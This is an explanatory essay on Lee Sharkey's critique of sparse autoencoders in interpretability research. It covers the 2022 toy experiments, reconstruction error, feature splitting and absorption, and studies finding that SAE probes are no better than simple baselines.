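# Lee Sharkey's critique of sparse autoencoders and his turn to parameter decomposition

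## Sparse autoencoders and Sharkey's early case for them, 2022–2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break up the internal activity of a larger one into pieces that a person can label. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Lee Sharkey worked on SAEs as a research engineer at the AI safety company Conjecture and then co-founded Apollo Research, according to *Lee Sharkey*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS. In 2025 he moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, as he explained in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the method he now prefers to SAEs.

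A network's parameters are the weights it learns in training, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change from one input to the next. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, each token (a word or word fragment) has a running vector of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, whose units are called neurons.

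Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, so a researcher can't start by giving each neuron a single label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). All three features affect the first neuron's value, so the neuron looks polysemantic even though each feature has its own direction. The arrangement depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.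 If only f₁ is active, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0) and f₁ is clearly the source. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as when no feature is active.

An SAE is a way of getting the three directions back when all one can observe is the two neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project that Sharkey supervised, give a compact version. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix M, adds a bias b and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

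c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The vector c has one entry for each latent, and there are usually more latents than x has dimensions. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, x̂ = Σ cᵢfᵢ. These directions, each of length 1, make up the dictionary. In this version they are simply the rows of M, though other SAEs learn separate encoder and decoder matrices. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

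where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is α times the sum of the entries of c. Fixing the directions at length 1 closes a loophole, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by growing the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions above, with b = 0 and α = 0.1, and the input is x = (2, 0). Multiplying gives (2, −1, −1), and ReLU turns this into c = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. A different dictionary containing (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) could also reconstruct x exactly, but it would need both entries at strength 1.25, for a loss of 0.25. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary that reconstructs x with one latent. The penalty also makes latents slightly too small. Lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 in squared error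 but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss is lower. Sharkey later listed this undershooting among the faults of SAEs.

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations.

### The toy experiment of December 2022

In 2022 it was unclear whether minimising this loss would find the directions that had produced the data. An SAE might instead find a different set that also reconstructed the activations with a low loss. In December of that year Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, tested this on artificial data whose true directions they knew.

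They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, which gave them twice as many features as dimensions. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about five of these directions, scaled by random strengths between 0 and 1, with some features turning up more often than others. The SAEs saw only the sums. To score a trained dictionary D against the set F of true features, the team took each true feature, found the learned direction closest to it, and averaged the results:

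MMCS(D, F) = (1/|F|) Σ_f max_d cos(d, f)

This is the mean max cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a perfect recovery scores 1 regardless of the order of the latents. The team pointed out that the measure ignores surplus latents, so having the same feature twice in a dictionary doesn't affect the score.

The simple method worked, which slightly surprised the team. With a dictionary of the correct size, the SAEs recovered the true features when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. At a fixed coefficient of 0.1, dictionaries from one to eight times the correct size also did well, though the score fell slowly as they grew. Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, at least partly because the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly".

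In the toy results, when the penalty was too low, the SAEs reached a low reconstruction error but failed to recover the true features. A researcher therefore could not have told good dictionaries from bad ones from reconstruction error alone.

The experiment showed that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty can find those directions. The team had built its synthetic data to meet that condition. Other researchers soon objected that twice as many features as dimensions was too easy a case, and Sharkey agreed that real networks probably involve much stronger interference. Synthetic data have since become more demanding. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) adds hierarchies of features (a poodle is a dog, and a dog is an animal) and scales to hundreds of thousands of features, but it still names the lack of known true features in language models as a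 key obstacle to improving SAEs.

### "Only one way to be right"

For a real network there is no list of true features to score against, so the team needed another way to pick the penalty and the dictionary size. They proposed looking for three signs. The first was dead latents, which never activate and which began to appear in the toy data once the dictionary was too big or the penalty too high. The second was a flat stretch in the loss as the penalty rose. The third was agreement between dictionaries, measured by training SAEs of several sizes and computing the MMCS between each one and those larger than it.

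The agreement test was based on the idea that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right". Two SAEs of the correct size should both learn the true features and so match each other. An SAE that is too small should learn blends of features, or only the most common ones, and match the other less well. If one SAE is too large, its extra latents should die or duplicate others, and they won't affect the comparison. Agreement should therefore be highest when the smaller dictionary is the correct size.

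This approach depends on two assumptions. The first is that a unique correct dictionary exists, which is true for the toy data because the experimenters built it in. The second is that a dictionary of the wrong size will disagree with dictionaries of similar size. This second assumption looks doubtful even on the toy data, where agreement seems to have been highest at half the correct size. That would be expected if a small SAE learns the most frequent true features first and omits the rest. All its features would then have matches in the larger dictionary, even though it lacked half of the true features.

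The team then applied all three tests to a six-layer language model of about 31 million parameters, training SAEs on the activations of its MLP layers. The plots did not resemble the toy ones. In the layer the team considered representative, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries. The loss dropped sharply at one point but had no clear peak to indicate a dictionary size, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. The team described this as very weak evidence, and Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because readers gave it too much weight.

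Dictionaries may disagree because the SAEs were too small or had not trained for long enough, or because real activations contain noise that the toy data lacked. There may also be no consistent set of true features to find. The team listed this possibility, suggesting that a feature might be better described by a spread of directions than by a single one. The agreement test can't separate these explanations. Agreement between SAEs can support the idea of a unique dictionary, but disagreement can't rule it out, because bigger SAEs trained for longer might agree.

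Longer training did help, at least on a very small model. In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented slides in *Minor sparse coding update* on a language model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, and on toy data with eight times as many features as dimensions. The plots for the model and the toy data now looked much more alike, and the team attributed the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained SAEs. Their sample of latents included one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", but also several that they marked as polysemantic.

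The uniqueness assumption has since come into doubt. Sharkey later co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee* lists under 2025. In a June 2025 interview, Filan (2025, *41*) asked him whether a network has a true decomposition at all, and Sharkey said he was undecided. He said that toy models can have one because somebody designed them that way, but that for natural networks the best available explanation may be the shortest.

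### From toy data to language models

Cunningham and colleagues moved the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models, and mainly studied their residual streams. Anthropic's team was working in parallel, and Bricken and colleagues published their own SAE paper in October 2023. (The conference version of the Cunningham paper puts Robert Huben first, so it also goes by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).)

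Unlike in the toy experiment, nobody knew the true features of Pythia, so the researchers tested whether people could understand the latents and whether the latents affected what the model did. To test whether the latents were understandable, they had GPT-4 write a short description of a latent from text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other fragments, half strongly activating and half random. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

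On average, the SAE latents scored well above the model's default coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage was largest in the early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, the SAE did only about as well as ICA, and in the final layer it barely improved on the alternatives. Individual scores also varied a lot. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring of these was a latent for the number 5 that also responded to personal names.

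So the scores support the claim that SAE latents are easier to describe than the alternatives more strongly than the claim that each latent stands for one concept. They may not even reflect what the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAE quality metrics are broadly similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights.

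The second part tested cause and effect on one task. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, the model should complete it with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the values of the latents in one layer. They then ran the original sentence, overwrote some of its latents with the saved values, and measured how close the output came to the "Vanessa" output. In layer 11, which they report in detail, changing a few SAE latents brought the output closer than changing the same number of PCA components, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA.

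This is better evidence than the labels because it shows that the latents affect the model's output and are not just convenient summaries of text. But the evidence is limited because the task is simple and other researchers had already studied it. The sparser dictionaries also could not bring the output as close to the target in the end, since they had lost more of the original activations.

The paper's appendices contain some doubts about sparse autoencoders. When the researchers varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that "there is not a single correct way to decompose activation spaces", but wanted many more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion. They also tried to use the model's weights to connect latents in layer 4 to latents in layer 5, but found no meaningful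 connections.

Sharkey's own reservations went further. After both 2023 papers had come out, he still expected SAEs to be a central method for the foreseeable future. But he thought they probably did not learn the features that matter most to the network's functioning, because they find directions that are separable in the activations, and the network may not rely on those distinctions. He also thought the features they learned were probably too fine-grained. He added that SAEs offer no automatic way to summarise how features interact.

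Cunningham and colleagues also found that their SAE left out information the model used. When they replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. They suggested training future SAEs to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations.

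## Reconstruction error and the attempts to repair SAEs, 2024 to early 2025

Despite his doubts about SAEs, Sharkey built his next research agenda, "Sparsify", around them. In it, published in April 2024, he treated their faults as problems that a community of researchers could largely fix within about a year.

Sharkey judged interpretability methods by a trade-off between the accuracy of a description and its length. A printout of a network's weights is perfectly accurate but far too long, and it means nothing to a reader. A list of neurons is shorter, but each polysemantic neuron needs a long explanation in words. SAEs seemed to do well on both counts, and Sharkey wrote that he harped on about them so much that it had become "a point of personal embarrassment". Their loss rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents, and people can usually describe a latent more briefly than a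 neuron.

Sharkey wanted to train an SAE at every layer and then learn how the latents in one layer produce the latents in the next. The result would be a "decompiled" copy of the network that computes with latents throughout. Any error in one layer would feed into the next, so the SAEs had to improve first. He and his collaborators already had early results on three faults in SAEs.

One was the L1 penalty, which is the same for one latent at strength 2 as for two latents at strength 1, so it doesn't discourage an SAE from learning the same direction twice. In toy data it produced more latents than there were true features. Sharkey and Ben Wright proposed raising each strength to a power below 1 before adding them up. With a power of ½, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, for the single latent and 2 for the pair. The change seemed to help on some real models, though Sharkey warned that results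 might be mixed. A commenter pointed out that the slope of this penalty grows without limit near zero, so it may eliminate weakly active latents altogether.

The L1 penalty also causes SAEs to systematically underestimate activations. Wright tried to correct this by fine-tuning SAEs after training, with what Sharkey called real but modest success. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a reply on the page *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies* that Sharkey had changed his mind about the penalty. Conmy later co-wrote the paper that introduced Gated SAEs, which largely fix the underestimate by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

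The remaining fault was that an SAE may learn latents that don't matter to the network, and it turned out to be the most awkward one for the whole approach.

### Objections to the agenda

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the agenda assumed too much. He said he would bet against "mild tweaks on SAEs" producing short, understandable explanations that could replace the parts of a model they described and still meet a set standard of accuracy. The model with those replacements would have to predict text better than one trained with 75% of the original's compute. He gave this kind of bottom-up interpretability about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research.

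Sharkey replied that he was not totally convinced SAEs were the ultimate solution either, but they were the best method available, and imperfect methods can still teach researchers something. He also thought the accuracy required depends on the use. Auditing for deception might require explaining only a tiny part of the network, whereas building interpretability tools that stay reliable when developers train against them might require explaining nearly all of it.

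Erik Jenner, another commenter, questioned whether sparse descriptions are short, because an SAE has more latents than the layer has dimensions and also loses some accuracy. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for every input, which would be as sparse as possible but useless. Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network's behaviour on a whole dataset. A dictionary with one latent per input would grow as fast as the dataset, while a good one would describe new inputs as combinations of latents it already had. This answers the extreme case, but Sharkey conceded that he had no formal definition of description length, so nobody could yet check whether SAEs reduce it.

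### Training SAEs on the network's output

Sharkey proposed changing what the SAE has to reproduce so that it would find latents that matter to the network. Braun, Taylor and colleagues tested the idea on GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024).

Instead of comparing the reconstruction â with the original activations a, an end-to-end SAE puts â back into the network and lets the remaining layers run. It then compares the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y:

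L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, scaled by φ. The network's weights stay frozen, and this loss does not require â to resemble a.

The SAE could therefore get the right output even if the later layers computed it differently than in the original network. To discourage this, the team also trained a version whose loss includes the squared difference between the original and new activations at every later layer.

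They compared the SAEs by running GPT2-small on each one's output and measuring how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. GPT2-small's normal loss is 3.139. The team chose the three SAEs in the table, all for the residual stream at layer 6, because they raise the loss by similar amounts. A latent counts as in use if it fired at least once on 500,000 tokens.

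| What the SAE has to match | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at layer 6 (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-only SAE performed as well as the standard SAE with 60% fewer active latents. The version that also matched later activations used 42% fewer latents than the standard SAE and raised the loss slightly less. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. The second version's automated interpretability scores were no worse than the standard SAE's, and were better in some comparisons. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

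This suggests that rebuilding activations is the wrong target. If 27.5 latents per token can preserve the output as well as 69.4, many of the standard SAE's latents reduce an error that has little effect on the output. Squared error doesn't depend on how later layers use a direction. Suppose activations vary by 10 units along a direction that later layers ignore, and by 1 unit along a direction that determines the next word. Leaving out the second direction completely adds 1² = 1 to the squared error, the same as getting the first direction wrong by 10%.

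Braun and colleagues found a real case of this at layer 10. The direction along which activations vary most in that layer mainly separates the first token of a text from the rest. They replaced the component along this direction at all later positions with values from other texts. The model's output barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tried. The standard SAE still reconstructed the component accurately. It also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from that direction, in a region where the SAE trained to match activations in later layers had only 2.

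The comparison gives the new SAEs an advantage, because they are trained on almost the same quantity that the team used to score them. The team answered that an explanation should preserve the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. I find the layer 10 case more convincing than the scores, because swapping the component tests the network itself and doesn't depend on how anyone trained an SAE.

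Matching the network's output is not a good enough target on its own either. The SAEs trained this way learned quite different latents when the team changed the random seed, and they produced very different activations in later layers. Adding the later activations to the loss fixed both problems, but it also meant that the loss again partly rewarded reconstructing activations that the network may not use.

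### How much of the model is missing

A rise of 0.145 in cross-entropy increases GPT2-small's perplexity from about 23 to about 27. Whether that is acceptable depends on what it is compared with.

Researchers often report the fraction of loss recovered. They measure how much the loss rises when they delete the layer's activations or replace them with their average, then calculate what fraction of that increase the SAE avoids. For example, if deletion raised GPT2-small's loss to 10, an SAE that raised it by 0.145 would score 98%. But weak models also score well on this scale. One speaker in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* pointed out that GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4 by this measure. The speaker roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. The speaker preferred to ask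 how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss.

Explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that a method reproduces, can also make an SAE look better than it is. In a weekend experiment, stefanhex tried k-means clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the nearest of a fixed list of cluster centres. It explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. In stefanhex's view, this was not evidence for or against SAEs. But it means that explaining 80% of the variance does not, on its own, indicate that an SAE has found the network's features.

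In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k most active latents on each token and so needs no L1 penalty. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Greenblatt's threshold was 75%, and his test was harder because it required explanations that people could understand, in addition to accurate reconstructions. The result doesn't formally settle his bet, but the SAE fell far short of his threshold on reconstruction alone.

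The team also measured how the error falls with more SAE training. They divided the squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, and fitted this curve:

normalised error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. According to the formula, halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. An SAE with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15, though that much compute is far beyond the range the team tested. Letting more latents fire on each token also lowers the error but lengthens the description.

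Some of the lost performance might come from feeding the network slightly unnatural activations, so the loss could overstate how much information the SAE had missed. Wes Gurnee tested a version of this idea in GPT-2 small in 2024. For each reconstruction, he picked a random point at the same distance from the original activation vector and fed that into the network instead. The SAE's reconstructions changed the output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, so the size of the error alone couldn't explain the damage. The SAE's underestimation of activations did not account for the difference either.

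Random points may be too easy a comparison, however, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the test later that year with perturbations that better matched real activations, and the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. They also found that end-to-end latents had no stronger effect on the output than standard ones, which gives reason for caution about the gains Braun and colleagues reported. Gao's compute figure doesn't depend on either comparison.

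### Dark matter

Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied SAE reconstruction errors in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used "dark matter" for the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained. Chris Olah had already used the phrase in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* when discussing features too rare for SAEs to find.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation vector could predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of the variation in its size from token to token. This would not be possible if the errors were noise. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high errors on mostly the same passages.

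The half of the error that a linear function can predict may include ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned, some of which a larger dictionary could learn. The other half looks harder to fix, because it contained fewer unlearned features and new SAEs trained on it performed worse. A more thorough search for the best combination of latents on each token reduced it only very slightly. It also accounted for its proportional share of the damage to the model's output.

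### The 2025 review and the state of the repairs

By January 2025 Sharkey was leading a broad review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which set out the case against SAEs at length. His co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom, including Conmy, had helped to develop SAEs.

The review argues that SAE reconstructions lose too much of what the network computes. It cites Gao's 10% figure and evidence from Engels and colleagues that the errors have structure. Both points matter if a researcher wants to use an SAE as a stand-in for the network. An explanation in terms of latents describes the weaker model that runs on the reconstructions, and some of the original network's abilities may depend on what the SAE left out. Structured errors, unlike random ones, would not be spread evenly and could hide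 the same kind of computation every time.

Sharkey and colleagues also objected that SAEs take a lot of compute to train on large models, assume that features are linear directions, and don't explain the geometry of those directions. They argued that SAEs use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, which is doubtful, and may lack the concepts that users need. They also objected that SAEs break up activations without explaining the mechanisms that produce them.

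Defenders of SAEs can reply that the error has been shrinking. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged above. On Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs beat standard ones even when the standard dictionaries were 50% larger. Another repair fine-tunes the language model instead of the SAE, so that the model works better with the SAE's output. This narrows the gap in loss, but the SAE then describes the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

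Training larger dictionaries has also become more efficient. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire at Goodfire reported fitting an SAE with 1,048,576 latents onto a single GPU by storing most of the numbers in training less precisely. But if Gao's curve holds for other models, more efficient training will reduce the error only slowly. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work in 2025, which used transcoders, still included separate "error nodes" in its diagrams for what the transcoders had missed.

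## Feature splitting, absorption and the negative results of 2025

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could give a misleading account of a network, because it might draw distinctions that the network does not use. Sharkey explained this worry to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 with an example about cats. Suppose a researcher finds one group of activations for cats in one position and another for cats in a second position. The researcher would find these two groups whether the network used the difference or applied the same computation to both. In Sharkey's view, a network has a variable only if it computes with that variable.

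Larger SAEs draw more of these distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. They called this feature splitting.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, told Sharkey that he had always thought of splitting as good because a bigger SAE gives finer resolution, such as separating "vanilla" into French vanilla and normal vanilla. Sharkey replied that if a network handles all cat positions alike, explaining each one separately is wasted work. He acknowledged that there might be a dictionary size at which every latent matches a variable the network uses, but he saw no reason to expect one. Some groups of latents might need merging while others needed further splitting.

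The cat example is hypothetical, but Braun and colleagues found some evidence for the same point in 2024. Split latents tend to point in similar directions, so the team measured how close each latent was to its nearest neighbour. The average cosine similarity was 0.166 higher in a standard SAE than in one trained only on the network's output. This suggests that some splitting helps reconstruct activations but not the network's predictions. But the standard SAE's average was only 0.04 higher than that of an SAE also trained to match later activations, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison.

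### Elephants and the letter "e"

Sharkey's other example was feature absorption, which he called a particularly pathological case of splitting. A small SAE has a latent for words that begin with "e", while a larger SAE has one latent for "elephant" and another for all other words that begin with "e". A researcher who labelled the second of these "begins with e" might never notice that it excludes "elephant".

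Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "begins with e" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "elephant" activates both at strength 1. Two separate latents would incur an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by adding the "begins with e" direction to the "elephant" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word.

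The team got this result in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, even though it had enough latents to represent each feature separately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) states more generally that sparse dictionaries stably recover features when turning one feature off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. "Elephant" and "begins with e" don't meet this condition, because "elephant" can't be active when "begins with e" is off.

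Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Google's Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. They compared latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property from a network's activations.

One SAE had a latent that fired on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", which the model could spell. A different latent fired on "short". It pointed about a fifth as strongly in the probe's "starts with s" direction but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After the researchers removed its component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model was using the "starts with s" information on this word, but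 that information was in the SAE's latent for "short" rather than its general latent for words starting with "s".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the expected latents don't activate at all and one other latent dominates. The measure covers only first-letter features and doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. The results don't show how often SAEs absorb concepts that matter more for safety, such as deception.

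These results partly support Labenz. The team also found a "starts with L" latent that had split into one for capital "L" and one for lowercase "l". They didn't think this was necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and a user may want either level of detail. The finer-resolution view fits clean splits like this one but not absorption, where the general latent has arbitrary gaps.

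One repair targets those gaps directly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, the loss adds up the errors:

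L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "begins with e" but none for "elephant", the general latent has to fire on elephants or that dictionary's reconstruction suffers.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that simple changes to training can reduce failures once thought fundamental. This counts against Sharkey's remark in the interview that there is no obvious way to avoid absorption with SAEs, although he added that his criticism might not apply to other kinds of sparse dictionary.

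Matryoshka SAEs don't resolve his question about the cats, because one can have latents for both "cat" and "cat in this position" without indicating which the network uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that separate training runs are not guaranteed to find the same latents.

### Testing for one correct dictionary

When Sharkey searched for the right dictionary size in 2022, he assumed that there was one correct dictionary to find. He later helped to test that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), led by Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its units are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken into smaller ones.

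They tested completeness by "stitching" SAEs of different sizes. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it.

On GPT-2 small, the team compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one, and adding latents like these to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.589 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE.

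Many of the remaining latents were sparser versions of what the smaller SAE already had. Some resembled several of its latents, which suggested that the larger SAE was combining concepts. The paper illustrates this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

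To test whether latents are atomic, the team trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It had to rebuild each direction from about four pieces in a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The pieces also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE.

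Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain compounds of several. They advised researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the features of large ones are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it reconstructed, and it is an SAE itself, so the features it finds may have the same faults. The Einstein result also doesn't rule out that the network uses "Einstein" as a single unit in some computations. The team studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and was unsure whether canonical units exist.

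### SAEs on practical tasks

Several groups meanwhile asked whether SAEs were useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Their team had built Gemma Scope and put much of its effort into SAEs.

They expected SAEs to do well when the test data differed from the training data, because a probe on raw activations can pick up on accidental patterns and a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request) and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

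The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data, with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, contrary to the team's prediction. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

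SAEs did help the team debug its data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data, so that they would not credit SAEs with lucky wins. They also tried conditions they thought would favour SAEs: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Where they could not trust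 the validation data, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. With ordinary data, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAEs when they took each latent's highest activation across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token. Newer kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, were not significantly better than older ones.

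One failure closely resembles the over-narrow latents that worry Sharkey. A latent for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score dropped to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The test doesn't show whether the network itself has one concept covering both languages.

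A method can fail on a task like this and still describe the network correctly. One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by Kantamneni and Engels, argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. The network may not represent the target concept at the chosen layer, or the concept may be a mixture of many atomic features. An ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, which a probe restricted to a few latents can't do. Someone replied that the results matter little to people who only want to use SAEs to discover features, but still make SAEs less useful in practice.

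Smith and colleagues similarly noted that the "harmful intent" in their own experiment may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. They stopped prioritising SAE research because several groups had looked for tasks where SAEs beat simple methods and had found few. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour.

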